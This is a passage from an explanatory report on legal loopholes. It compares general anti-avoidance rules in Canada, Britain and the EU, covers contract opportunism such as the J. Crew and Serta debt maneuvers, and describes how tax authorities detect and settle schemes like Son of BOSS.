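2. Was there an avoidance transaction, meaning one that the taxpayer did not arrange primarily for genuine non-tax purposes?
3. Was the avoidance abusive, meaning that it defeated the object, spirit or purpose of the provisions the taxpayer used?

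The taxpayer has to disprove the first two, but the government must prove abuse, and the taxpayer wins if abuse is unclear. In *Canada Trustco*, a mortgage company bought truck trailers, leased them back to the seller and deducted their cost over time. Other arrangements protected it from almost all the financial risk. The government argued that Parliament meant these deductions for people who bear a real economic cost. But the judges found that the provisions based deductions on the asset's legal cost, whatever the buyer's risk, and the company won. An American court applying the two limbs might well have ruled against the company.

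The Canadian government won *Deans Knight* (2023) in the Supreme Court. A struggling drug company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law stops a company from using old losses in a new business after somebody acquires control of it. Control normally means having enough votes to elect a majority of the board. An investor arranged to get most of the company's value, and a strong say over what it did next, without acquiring those votes. The company then started an investment business and deducted the old losses from its profits. The Court held that Parliament wanted to stop new owners from buying losses, and that the investor had obtained the equivalent of control. One judge dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes.

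In 2024 the Canadian Parliament strengthened the rule. A transaction now counts as avoidance if getting a tax benefit was one of its main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse, which moves Canadian law away from *Canada Trustco* and closer to section 7701(o). Parliament also added a 25% penalty and gave the tax authority three more years to reassess. Taxpayers can avoid both by disclosing the transaction. They can also avoid the penalty if they relied on a court decision or official guidance about a nearly identical transaction.

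Britain's rule, enacted in 2013, targets a narrower class of schemes. HMRC must show that the arrangements "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which lawyers call the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if someone else could reasonably disagree. Before using the rule, HMRC must get an opinion from an independent advisory panel, whose members mostly come from business and the tax professions. Judges must consider the opinion but don't have to follow it. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel concluded that a company's scheme to reward its directors with gold bullion was not reasonable.

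Since 2019, Article 6 of the European Union's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required every member state to have a rule against corporate tax avoidance. National authorities must ignore an arrangement that is not "genuine" if one of its main purposes was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

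| | What makes a scheme fail | Who has to prove it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No meaningful economic change, or no substantial non-tax purpose | Usually the taxpayer must disprove it | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed |
| Canada | It defeats the purpose of the provisions used | The government, once there is an avoidance transaction | 25% of the tax benefit, unless disclosed |
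| Britain | No reasonable person could think it reasonable | HMRC | 60% of the tax advantage |
| European Union | It is not genuine and defeats the purpose of the law | National law decides | National law decides |

The basic remedy is much the same everywhere. The tax authority recalculates the tax as if the scheme had not produced its benefit, and the taxpayer pays the difference with interest. That alone does little to deter taxpayers from trying such schemes, and Britain added a penalty in 2016.

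### The objection from certainty

The classic case against such doctrines is *Inland Revenue Commissioners v. Duke of Westminster* (1936). The duke could not deduct his gardener's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments made under a formal deed. He therefore signed deeds promising his servants regular payments, on the understanding that they would claim in wages only the difference between those payments and their usual pay. The House of Lords upheld the arrangement. Lord Tomlin said that every man is entitled to arrange his affairs so that he owes less tax. He objected to replacing law that people can know beforehand with a court's later view of a transaction's substance.

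British judges have moved some way from this. Since *Ramsay* (1981), they have been willing to treat a prearranged series of steps as a whole when they interpret a tax statute. But the objection is still strong, partly because governments accept its premise. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, a description of American law from before 2010, says that taxpayers may generally rely on the detailed rules when planning their transactions, but that courts may deny the tax benefits even to someone who has followed those rules literally.

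Business groups made this point when Liberty Global asked for a rehearing. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* described the IRS's approach as "I know it when I see it". In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the relevance requirement "an important guardrail" and accused the majority of discarding it. The complaint is stronger in the United States than elsewhere because a company that misjudges a vague standard in good faith still owes a penalty of at least 20%.

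One defense of a vague rule is that it troubles few people. A business that builds a factory or borrows to expand does not need to know exactly which transactions lack economic substance. The uncertainty falls mainly on people whose transactions have little purpose besides tax, and a cautious taxpayer can avoid doubtful transactions. But the rule can also create uncertainty about some ordinary choices. A company may have no reason except tax to finance itself with debt instead of shares, and Congress never meant to penalize that. A 2010 committee report listed such choices as basic business transactions, but the statute does not include the list. The majority in *Liberty Global* did not decide whether a basic transaction on its own is exempt.

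Governments can also reduce the uncertainty. In Canada, taxpayers can ask the tax authority for an advance ruling on whether the general anti-avoidance rule will apply to their plan. Britain's panel publishes anonymized opinions that show later taxpayers what it considers unreasonable. Advance rulings help Americans less, because the IRS does not ordinarily issue them on whether a transaction has economic substance.

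### Do these rules reduce avoidance?

The evidence on whether general rules reduce avoidance is too weak to justify the confidence on either side. A national rule usually applies to every company from the same day, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. It also tends to arrive with other reforms. China's rule took effect in 2008 under a law that also cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%. If companies avoided less tax afterwards, it may have been because the lower rate gave them less to gain from avoidance.

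The evidence on enforcement is better. *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman, 2012) compared American public companies facing different chances of an audit. When the chance rose from 19% to 37%, companies paid nearly two percentage points more of their income in tax. This fits the exploiter's test, in which the chance of defeat matters more than the size of the penalty. It also suggests that a broad doctrine deters little avoidance unless an audit is likely.

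### What a court needs in order to undo a scheme

Judges must identify a rule's purpose to apply any of these doctrines well. The Canadian cases depended almost entirely on this. The mortgage company won because the judges found no purpose in the rule beyond applying the legal cost of the trailers, and the drug company lost because they found a policy against trading in losses. Leo Katz's objection therefore matters in practice, because the taxpayer will often deserve to win when a provision is a compromise between several aims.

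Judges also need a record of the steps. Gregory's dates showed that Averill had done nothing but pass on some shares. Patel's emails showed that he had chosen the premiums for their tax effect. Liberty Global's advisers gave their plan a code name, Project Soy, and went through sixteen versions of it, and the company kept the papers. Without such records, a tax authority would find it harder to prove that separate steps belonged to one plan, or that nobody had a business reason for them. (How authorities find schemes in the first place is a matter of audits and disclosure rules, which come later.)

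Undoing a scheme after the fact works only if the government can still collect the tax from someone. Gregory dissolved Averill within a week, so if the company had owed the tax, the commissioner would have had to pursue whoever received its assets. The tax fell on Gregory herself, who was easy to find. Liberty Global paid the disputed tax before asking for a refund, so the government already had the money.

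The tax authority also needs time, and it can lose part of a case on procedural grounds. The IRS normally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax, and disputes then continue for much longer. Gregory's case ended more than six years after her sale. The court refused to rehear *Liberty Global* more than seven and a half years after the sale of Telenet. Patel's penalties for 2013 were still before the Tax Court in November 2025, and by then the IRS had lost the economic substance penalty for that year because an agent had failed to get a supervisor's approval in the required way.

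## How does contract law treat a party that exploits the wording?

A party that exploits a contract's wording usually keeps its gains if the wording clearly allows what it did. Courts step in mainly when the party acted in bad faith, the result is grossly unfair, or the wording has another reasonable meaning. Unlike in tax cases, where the government pursues the scheme, the injured party has to sue at its own expense, and judges often reply that it could have bargained for better wording.

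### Equity as a second layer of law

By the early fourteenth century, people in England who could not get justice from the ordinary courts were petitioning the Lord Chancellor, whose decisions grew into the law of equity. If a debtor repaid a loan but failed to get the debt formally cancelled, an ordinary court would let the lender collect again, even if the lender had promised not to sue. The Chancellor would leave the rule in place but order that lender not to use it. In *Dudley v. Dudley* (1705), the court of equity stopped an heir from using a technicality to delay a widow's rights in land for 99 years.

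In *Equity as Meta-Law*, Smith describes equity as law about law. Ordinary rules operate without reference to equity, while equity starts from their results and sometimes corrects them. Smith compares equity to a temperature control, which acts on a system that could run without it.

In Smith's account, judges need a reason to switch from the ordinary rules to this closer scrutiny. The main triggers are a breach of a well-known custom, signs of bad faith, and hardship out of proportion to anyone's benefit. A trigger does not decide the case, but the party with the suspicious advantage must often then justify it. For example, if a building extends slightly over a neighbor's boundary, a court will normally order the owner to remove it. The judge can refuse if removal would harm the owner far more than it would help the neighbor, unless the owner knew where the boundary was when building.

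Smith defines opportunism as undesirable behavior that rules written in advance cannot define, detect and deter at reasonable cost. Adding more rules may not help, because closing nine out of ten loopholes is sometimes no better than closing none, Smith writes. Evaders can also use clear rules as a guide, as they did with the 5,000-dollar purchase limit.

### When a narrow safety valve works best

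*A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-Opportunism* (Ayotte, Friedman and Smith, 2013) works out mathematically when this kind of correction helps. In one of its examples, a homeowner orders granite countertops from a builder. The amounts below are illustrative.

The contract names a particular granite because nobody can list every equally good substitute. The countertop costs the builder $20,000 and is worth $50,000 to the homeowner. One time in ten the named granite is unavailable, but the builder can fit a substitute that is just as good at the same cost. Damages for breach are $30,000, and investigating which granite the builder used costs a homeowner $5,000.

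A homeowner who likes the countertop does not investigate, because a one-in-ten chance of winning $30,000 is worth only $3,000. A homeowner who gets a bad countertop investigates and sues. The builder therefore always does good work, because it costs less than paying damages. The simple contract works well, partly because homeowners do not know exactly what they are entitled to.

Now suppose a fifth of homeowners are opportunists who know every term, can identify the granite for free, and sue over every substitute, however good it is. Each opportunist collects an average of $3,000. Builders cannot tell in advance who the opportunists are, so they raise the price for everyone by $600. If opportunists make up more than 60% of homeowners, no level of damages works, because damages high enough to keep builders doing good work would also give satisfied homeowners a reason to investigate and sue.

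A judge could refuse to award damages whenever a builder's substitute was as good as the granite named in the contract. But some dishonest builders may be able to install a worthless countertop and persuade the judge that it is just as good. If doing so is cheaper than honest work and the defense is always available, many dishonest builders will enter the market and homeowners will stop paying for quality.

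In the model, the solution is for courts to allow the builder's defense only when the homeowner looks like an opportunist. Suppose judges identify each type of homeowner correctly 70% of the time, and a fake countertop costs $5,000. Most opportunists now lose in court, so the price increase falls from $600 to $180. Dishonest builders lose 62% of their cases, which brings their average cost to $23,600. They stay out of the market because that is more than the $20,180 price.

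In their simulations, Ayotte and colleagues found that courts should use the safety valve more when contracts have more gaps, when more buyers are opportunists, and when judges are better at spotting opportunists. Courts should use it less when many sellers are ready to abuse it. They present these patterns as conjectures and have no data on how accurately real judges identify opportunists.

### Good faith, unfair bargains and ambiguous terms

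American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), a tenant leased property from a pension trust. The lease let the tenant buy the property cheaply if the two failed to agree on financing for improvements. The tenant asked for financing without mentioning this clause, the trust refused, and the tenant claimed the right to buy. The appeals court held that the tenant had acted in bad faith if it had deliberately taken advantage of the trust forgetting the clause, and sent the case back for a trial on what the tenant had intended. Judges can use good faith to control how a party uses a right, but normally cannot use it to add a protection the parties left out.

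Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain. Judges usually look for both harsh terms and some abuse of the other side's weakness, and courts of equity gave special attention to the old, the young and the ignorant. Courts may also read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which gives a company less reason to write vague terms into a standard form. Neither doctrine offers much help to large lenders whose own lawyers negotiated the contract.

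### J. Crew's trap door

In 2014 the American clothing retailer J. Crew renegotiated a $1.5 billion loan. Its trademarks were part of the collateral, the property that lenders can claim if a borrower doesn't pay. When the company got into further trouble, its advisers searched the agreement for loopholes. According to Ayotte and Badawi's *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, the section restricting J. Crew's investments had 21 exceptions. One let the company put $150 million into a subsidiary that had not guaranteed the loan. Another let such a subsidiary invest an unlimited amount elsewhere, including in an "unrestricted" subsidiary, which the loan's restrictions did not bind. The drafters had wanted J. Crew to be able to invest overseas without paying American tax on the profits.

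Starting in December 2016, J. Crew combined exceptions to move $250 million worth of trademarks through this "trap door", and the lenders lost their claim on them. J. Crew then used the trademarks to back new bonds, which it exchanged for old unsecured bonds that were coming due. The old bondholders had ranked behind the lenders, but now had first claim on some of the company's most valuable property.

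Other companies copied the maneuver, which became known as a dropdown. Neiman Marcus used it in 2018 and Revlon in 2019, and five companies did so in the second quarter of 2020, early in the pandemic. Lenders challenged several dropdowns in court, but *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) reports that those disputes always settled and that no court had ruled on whether the basic maneuver was allowed.

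### Serta, Mitel and the courts

In June 2020 the mattress maker Serta Simmons completed a different maneuver, called an uptier. In an uptier, a company gets a bare majority of its lenders to vote for new debt that ranks ahead of the existing loan, and in return lets only those lenders exchange their old loans for the new debt. No property changes hands. Serta's favored lenders put in $200 million of new money and received another $875 million of the new debt for their old loans, which put them ahead of the other lenders.

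Serta's loan agreement generally required equal treatment of lenders, but made an exception for "open market purchases" of loans by the company. Serta argued that its private exchange was such a purchase. A bankruptcy judge agreed in 2023 and also found that the deal met the duty of good faith. But on December 31, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an open market purchase has to take place on an open market, and that a private deal with chosen lenders does not count.

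On the same day, a New York appeals court ruled in favor of a similar exchange by Mitel, a telecommunications company. Mitel's agreement let the company buy back loans without requiring an open market. The two rulings are consistent because each court applied the wording of the agreement before it, and they show how much lenders' protection can depend on one phrase.

The excluded lenders in Serta waited four and a half years for the appeals ruling, which did not decide what they should receive. A trial on that question was scheduled for March 2026. A win can also come too late to matter. Mitel filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and Covenant Review's *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* (2026) reports that lenders recovered less than 1% on their original loans, whether or not they had joined the exchange. In other bankruptcies, the gap between favored and excluded lenders was large. At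 Hornblower, a cruise operator, favored lenders expected to recover everything and excluded lenders about 15.5%.

The Fifth Circuit's ruling did little to stop uptiers, which featured in 37 of the 47 debt maneuvers that Covenant Review counted in 2025. In one workaround, the favored lenders first agree to extend the repayment date of their loans, which puts them in a separate class. The company then offers an exchange to everyone in that class, so it technically treats the class's members equally. More new loans also have wording that lets borrowers avoid the ruling, for instance by expressly allowing private buybacks. The share rose from 23% in 2024 to 36% in 2025.

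A case about Incora, an aerospace supplier, raised the question, familiar from tax law, of whether to treat separate steps as one transaction. Incora needed the consent of two-thirds of its bondholders to release some collateral, so it issued extra bonds to friendly investors, whose votes produced that majority. A bankruptcy judge treated the two steps as one and voided part of the deal. In December 2025 a district judge upheld the deal, reasoning that the excluded bondholders could have bargained for protection. "This Court refuses to find any implied sacred rights," he wrote, using the market's term for provisions that a majority cannot change without the affected lenders' consent. The bondholders appealed in January 2026.

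### How quickly lenders closed the gaps

Lenders responded to each maneuver by asking for "blockers", clauses designed to prevent it. Buccola and Nini read 664 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022. Before Serta's uptier, about 40% of loans blocked uptiers, most of them by accident, through older terms that restricted buybacks. That share reached about 75% within a year and 85% within two. The share of loans requiring heightened consent before new debt could rank ahead of them rose from about 10% to 70%.

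The response to J. Crew was slower. Before J. Crew's deal, no contract in the sample had a clause to keep intellectual property out of unrestricted subsidiaries, and few had one over the next three years. Such clauses became common only after the dropdowns of 2020. About half of all loans allowed unrestricted subsidiaries throughout. Buccola and Nini conclude that many lenders accept the general risk of a dropdown because borrowers benefit from the flexibility, but object to losing hard-to-value assets such as trademarks.

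Covenant Review's *Software New Issue BSL Covenant Terms* follows a different set of loans up to 2025. Outside the software industry, the share of new loans with each blocker was:

| Year | J. Crew blocker | Serta blocker |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5% | 16% |
| 2021 | 35% | 39% |
| 2022 | 55% | 48% |
| 2023 | 60% | 56% |
| 2024 | 67% | 59% |
| 2025 | 72% | 65% |

9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) described both blockers as nearly standard in American loans by the first half of 2026. In Europe, Conway's *H1'26 European Leveraged Loans Wrap* (2026) found them in every buyout loan and full refinancing reviewed.

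New clauses do not protect lenders under older contracts, though. Miller (2026), in *Lens on Loopholes Q1'26 Update*, examined the loans in a major index and found that on March 31, 2026, more than nine years after J. Crew used its maneuver, 31.0% still allowed it and 34.2% allowed Serta's. The owner of the borrowing company seems to matter a great deal. J. Crew's maneuver was possible under 87% of the 31 loans to companies owned by the investment firm Blackstone, but under none of the ten loans to companies owned by Veritas Capital. J. Crew blockers are also less common in bonds than in loans. Moody's (2026) found them in only 32% of bonds issued in 2025, although the trap door is more dangerous in high-yield bonds, which usually lack the caps that limited J. Crew to $250 million.

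Blockers can have loopholes too. Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* describes one that, as drafted, would still have allowed a dropdown. In 2024 the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a subsidiary that was subject to the loan's restrictions but had not guaranteed the loan. Many blockers covered only unrestricted subsidiaries, so lenders began asking for a Pluralsight blocker as well. Covenant Review counted four debt maneuvers of all kinds in 2019 and 47 in 2025.

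Serta blockers may still help, since 41 of the 58 uptiers that Covenant Review examined took place under contracts without one. But many distressed companies have old loans, which are less likely to include a blocker, so it is unclear from this figure alone how many uptiers the blockers prevented.

### Why better contracts can have worse loopholes

Ayotte and Badawi built a computer simulation to explain why sophisticated parties keep leaving such gaps. Lawyers usually borrow terms from earlier contracts that seemed to work instead of writing a contract from scratch. The simulation models this with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves solutions by a process similar to biological evolution.

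In the simulation, a manager moves around a board of 100 squares, some of which hold investments. The manager would take any investment, good or bad. A contract of 128 terms, one for each situation the manager can meet, specifies when the manager may invest freely and when to move on. The contract gains 10 points for each good investment and loses 40 for each bad one. The program tests 200 contracts for 50 moves each, then creates a new generation by combining terms from pairs of contracts, favoring high-scoring ones, and changing a few terms at random. It repeats this for 300 generations.

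The best early contracts avoided losses by letting the manager do almost nothing. Later contracts distinguished good investments from bad ones, so they could allow more activity, and their scores rose. But more of their terms now mattered, so there were more places to make a mistake. When Ayotte and Badawi loosened the terms of a contract one at a time, loosening the most dangerous term also did more damage in later generations, because the manager had more freedom to exploit it.

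J. Crew's agreement fits this pattern. A ban on unrestricted subsidiaries would have closed the trap door but also deprived the company of a useful way to invest. Mistakes in the simulation are random, however, whereas a real lawyer can sometimes spot a dangerous term before signing.

### The Hovnanian default

Lenders and borrowers amend loan agreements one at a time, but an industry body can sometimes fix many contracts at once. In a credit default swap, the seller agrees to pay the buyer if a named company defaults on its debts. GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone, bought swaps on the American homebuilder Hovnanian, then offered it cheap financing on the condition that it deliberately miss an interest payment. Hovnanian could afford to pay, and one of its own subsidiaries held the bonds, so no outside investor would go unpaid. But the missed payment would still count as a default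 under the swaps.

Hovnanian skipped the payment of about $1 million in May 2018. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on the company, had already sued, and the American derivatives regulator had warned that such deals might amount to market manipulation. GSO and Solus settled, and Hovnanian paid before its grace period ran out. The swaps never paid out on the missed payment, and no court gave a final ruling on the scheme.

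In July 2019 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which writes the market's standard terms, published an amendment under which a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. This test requires some judgment, whereas the old one was mechanical. The amendment took about two years, but unlike a loan blocker, it also applied to existing contracts. From January 2020 it covered existing swaps between firms that had signed up to it.

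### Should courts leave opportunists alone?

One argument for leaving opportunists alone is that they help the law develop. They look for flaws that nobody else has a reason to find, and one well-publicized scheme can lead a whole market to improve its contracts. Buccola and Nini's findings give this some support. Lenders quickly blocked uptiers but continued to accept many dropdowns, so a court that banned both might have removed flexibility lenders were willing to grant.

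But a court of equity could have denied J. Crew its gain without banning the maneuver, leaving later borrowers free to negotiate an express right to do the same thing. Relying on opportunists to improve contracts also means that the first lenders they exploit bear the losses, while the improvements mostly benefit others.

Critics also object, as Lord Tomlin did in tax law, that people need to rely on the wording. In the seventeenth century the English jurist John Selden compared equity to a unit of length that changed with the size of each Chancellor's foot. Smith accepts that a general power to "do the right thing" would be destabilizing, so he wants judges to wait for a trigger such as bad faith. He also argues that equity makes ordinary rules more certain, because drafters can keep them simple instead of trying to anticipate every abuse.

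Smith's reply is persuasive only if judges can reliably recognize bad faith. The safety-valve model has the same weakness, because a judge who often mistakes ordinary buyers for opportunists will protect dishonest sellers. The case for equity is stronger for consumers than for large lenders, because lenders can write blockers into their next contract, while consumers usually have to accept a company's standard form.

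### When consumers have AI

AI could change the outcome of the countertop example by making it cheaper to check whether a builder followed the contract. If identifying the granite cost $500 instead of $5,000, even a satisfied homeowner would have a reason to investigate, because the expected damages are $3,000. Every homeowner would then behave like an opportunist, and builders would no longer gain anything by fitting a good substitute.

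In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* (2026), the law professor David Hoffman predicts how companies will respond to consumers who use AI in disputes. One New York tenant complained about broken laundry machines, and days later her landlord raised her rent by $6. She used ChatGPT to write a letter citing the city's rent rules, and the landlord fixed the machines. If thousands of people do this, companies might write more detailed contracts to remove ambiguity, but Hoffman points out that a language model can readily produce several reasons why even a clear exclusion does not apply. It has more trouble with a phrase like "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", because whether the judgment was reasonable depends on facts the tenant may not have.

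Hoffman therefore expects companies to make their grounds for refusing a claim vaguer and their procedures stricter, with short deadlines and more required documents. Courts apply the standards used against opportunists, but the company would be the first to apply these vague terms, and the consumer would have to challenge the result. AI can help consumers meet the deadlines, and judges may refuse to enforce some of the harshest ones, but Hoffman notes that consumers usually need a lawyer to argue that a deadline is unenforceable.

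The prediction is based on anecdotes and reasoning, and there is no data yet on how contracts have changed. Hoffman also expects a well-written complaint to have less influence once anyone can produce one for free. Companies would then care more about whether the consumer had filed a case or gone to a regulator, so the outcome would depend more on whether small claims courts and regulators could handle the extra complaints.

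## How do authorities discover loophole schemes and recover the money?

Authorities learn about loophole schemes from compulsory reports, audits, informants and the records of the people who sell the schemes. They then reassess the tax, often after offering a settlement. A scheme that stays hidden until the deadline for reassessment passes can succeed even if a court would have rejected it.

### Duties to report schemes

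American taxpayers must file a special form if they take part in a "reportable transaction". Two of the five categories of reportable transaction cover schemes the IRS already knows about. A listed transaction is the same as, or very similar to, one that the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance. A transaction of interest is one that the IRS suspects is tax avoidance but does not yet know enough about, as Journal of Accountancy's *When tax transactions must be reported* explains.

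The other three categories can reveal schemes the IRS has never seen, because they depend on features that often accompany avoidance. According to the IRS's *Requirements for filing Form 8886*, a company must report a plan if it paid an adviser at least $250,000 and had to keep the plan confidential. It must also report if it can get its fees back when the plan fails, or if it claims a loss of at least $10 million in one year. The toolmaker that made two opposite bets on the euro would have to report its $50 million loss because of its size.

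Freeman Law's *What are Tax Shelter Penalties?* puts the general penalty for failing to report at 75% of the tax saved. According to TaxConnections, the penalty for a listed transaction is capped at $200,000 a year, which is less than 2% of the $10.5 million the toolmaker hoped to save. It matters more that, for a transaction the IRS has listed, the deadline for reassessment does not start to run until somebody discloses it, and that penalties on the unpaid tax are higher.

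Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime places the main duty to report a scheme on its promoter, meaning a business that designs, sells or manages it. Promoters have five days to report after a trigger such as making the scheme available to clients, according to HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*. HMRC then issues a reference number, which the promoter passes to its clients to put on their tax returns. A company that designs its own scheme has 30 days to report after putting it into effect.

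Promoters who fail to disclose a scheme face penalties of up to £600 a day, or £5,000 a day after ignoring a tribunal's order. A tribunal can raise the initial penalty to as much as £1 million if the daily amounts total less than that. Users who leave the scheme's reference number off their returns owe £5,000 per scheme the first time and up to £10,000 for repeated failures. HMRC has been able to impose the promoters' penalties itself since March 18, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026).

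The European Union's DAC6 directive covers cross-border arrangements. Since 2020, advisers have had 30 days to report any arrangement with certain warning signs, and the taxpayer must report it if no adviser can. National authorities share these reports. Each country sets its own penalties, and the maximum ranges from €25,000 in Germany to more than €800,000 in the Netherlands. Britain stopped applying its version of DAC6 after leaving the EU, and LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes* notes that narrower international rules replaced it in March 2023.

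Reporting a scheme gives Parliament or the tax authority an early chance to respond, but it does not make the scheme unlawful. Publishing a list of schemes could teach people how to use them, so the IRS leaves out the details. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) turned 29 listed transactions into step-by-step strategies for testing AI models. Each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work.

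Disclosure works best on people willing to obey the law. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) reports that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly moved away from avoidance, while the remaining promoters redesign their schemes or use weak arguments to escape DOTAS. Disclosures have fallen, which could mean fewer schemes or more promoters hiding them.

### Audits and informants

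Audits and informants can expose unreported schemes. In American cases involving more than $2 million, an informant can normally receive 15% to 30% of what the IRS collects. In 2012 the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker who had revealed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans hide money. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has now started a similar program. *HMRC Kicks Off Tax Fraud Whistleblower Reward Program* (Janes, 2026) reports that HMRC can make large payments for information about serious fraud that leads to the recovery of at least £1.5 million.

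Such rewards probably expose evasion more easily than avoidance, because employees know that something is wrong when a colleague hides a bank account but may assume that the lawyers have approved a complicated transaction.

### Why authorities pursue promoters

One promoter can sell the same scheme to thousands of people. HMRC knows of 20 to 30 organizations selling mass-marketed schemes in Britain, and about 36,000 people used an avoidance scheme in 2022–23, which is more than a thousand users per promoter on average. Stopping a promoter prevents further sales, and its client list identifies past buyers. An ordinary audit catches one taxpayer, while obtaining the list raises the chance of detection in the deterrence formula for every client at once.

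Promoters also have fees and reputations to lose. American advisers who fail to report a listed transaction owe $200,000 or half their fees from it, whichever is larger. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted selling fraudulent shelters and agreed to pay $456 million. A Senate investigation had found that the firm earned $124 million in fees from four of its shelters.

HMRC can order a promoter to stop selling a scheme, and by the end of 2024 it had imposed 21 penalties totalling more than £41 million on promoters who ignored such orders. But the campaign group TaxWatch reported in *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) that HMRC was unlikely to collect a £1 million penalty from one promoter, and that nobody appeared to have prosecuted a promoter in the previous five years. HMRC also has a separate penalty for people who enable abusive schemes, but it used this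 fewer than five times a year from 2020–21 to 2023–24 (TaxWatch, 2025).

The market has still shrunk. HMRC estimates that schemes sold to individuals cost £1.5 billion in 2005–06 but only about £0.5 billion in its more recent figures. Using a new method, it estimates the loss for 2023–24 at £0.2 billion. The estimates do not show how much of the decline was caused by action against promoters, because other rules and the behavior of large firms changed over the same period.

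In *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025), HMRC set out plans to ban the promotion of schemes with no realistic prospect of success. It also wanted power to make banks, insurers and social media companies stop serving promoters who break the rules. HMRC expected the whole package to have a negligible effect on revenue. Many respondents to the consultation doubted that the measures would do much about promoters based abroad.

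Pursuing promoters also does not help authorities detect schemes that have no seller. If a company's own AI agent finds a loophole, the company will not appear on a promoter's client list, so authorities have to rely on the company's report or an audit.

### Son of BOSS

In December 1999 the IRS issued a notice against a tax shelter called BOSS, short for "bond and option sales strategy". IRS officials told the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration that promoters had created its successor, known as Son of BOSS, to get around the notice. But IRS announcements date the marketing of Son of BOSS to the late 1990s and 2000, so it may have begun before the notice.

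Suppose an investor has sold a business at a gain of $20 million. She borrows Treasury bonds and sells them for $20 million, so she has the cash but owes the bonds. She then transfers both the cash and the debt to a partnership. Her share of the partnership is worth almost nothing because the debt cancels out the cash. But promoters argued that the tax rules ignored the debt because its final amount was uncertain, and therefore treated her share as having cost $20 million. By that argument, she could sell the share for almost nothing, claim a $20 million loss and pay no tax on the sale of her business.

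Leading law firms, accounting firms and investment banks developed and marketed such deals. According to the inspector general's review, TIGTA's *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006), the IRS struggled to find them by screening returns one at a time because the deals ran through partnerships and investors reported the losses in different places, sometimes as lower sales revenue or a higher cost of goods sold. Irregularities in audits and a confidential informant eventually exposed the shelter.

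In August 2000 the IRS declared Son of BOSS transactions abusive and required promoters to keep lists of their investors. It later investigated 36 promoters to get those lists, and the Justice Department went to court when some refused. The investigations identified thousands of potential investors in Son of BOSS and other shelters. In the 90 days before it announced a settlement offer on May 5, 2004, the IRS learned of at least 500 previously undisclosed transactions (IRS 2004). It estimated the unpaid tax at more than $6 billion.

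Investors had until June 21 to accept. They had to give up all the claimed losses and pay the tax with interest, plus a penalty of 10% or 20% unless they had already disclosed the transaction. In return, they could deduct the fees they had paid to promoters. Anyone who refused faced a 40% penalty and could not use the IRS's internal appeals process, though they could still go to court.

More than 1,500 taxpayers applied to settle by the deadline, according to the IRS's *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative* (2004). By March 2005, the IRS had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 of them, including more than $100 million from one taxpayer (IRS, 2005). By that July, the total was above $3.7 billion and the IRS expected it to approach $4 billion, according to its *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* (2005). About 750 taxpayers remained outside the settlement,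 and more than 100 cases were in court.

The IRS spent about $36 million on the settlement program and collected $3.7 billion, or about $100 for each dollar spent. The $3.7 billion included interest and penalties, while the $6 billion estimate covered only tax, so the settlement had recovered less than 62% of the missing tax five years after the notice. Later audits and lawsuits could add to that.

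The terms were also less severe than they sounded. In 41 settlements that TIGTA checked, investors owed $80.7 million in tax but only $4.1 million in penalties. They had paid promoters $17.2 million in fees, about four times the penalties. A later review, *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact*, found that the settlement did little to change how well investors filed and paid their taxes afterwards.

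### Deadlines and payment in advance

The usual three-year deadline for reassessment was too short for some Son of BOSS cases. By July 2005 the IRS had lost the chance to collect $21.9 million in tax on 71 returns. Congress had responded in 2004 by keeping the period open for undisclosed listed transactions until one year after somebody disclosed them. TIGTA thought a year was too short because the IRS had taken an average of 877 days to go from identifying an investor to assessing the tax. More than half of that time passed before an examination began. The IRS objected that these cases were not typical because it had deliberately delayed them to develop its legal arguments.

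Some American states allowed more time, and California gave its officials up to eight years. Longer deadlines help authorities recover more money but leave honest taxpayers unsure for longer about what they owe.

Interest compensates the government for waiting, but only if the taxpayer can still pay when the case ends. Britain addresses this risk with accelerated payment notices, introduced in 2014. HMRC can issue one if a scheme falls under DOTAS or the general anti-abuse rule, or resembles a scheme that has already failed in court. The taxpayer then has 90 days to pay the disputed tax or object to the notice, as the payroll institute's *HMRC brings in record £1 billion from avoidance crackdown* (2015) explains. The case continues, and HMRC repays the money with interest if the taxpayer wins.

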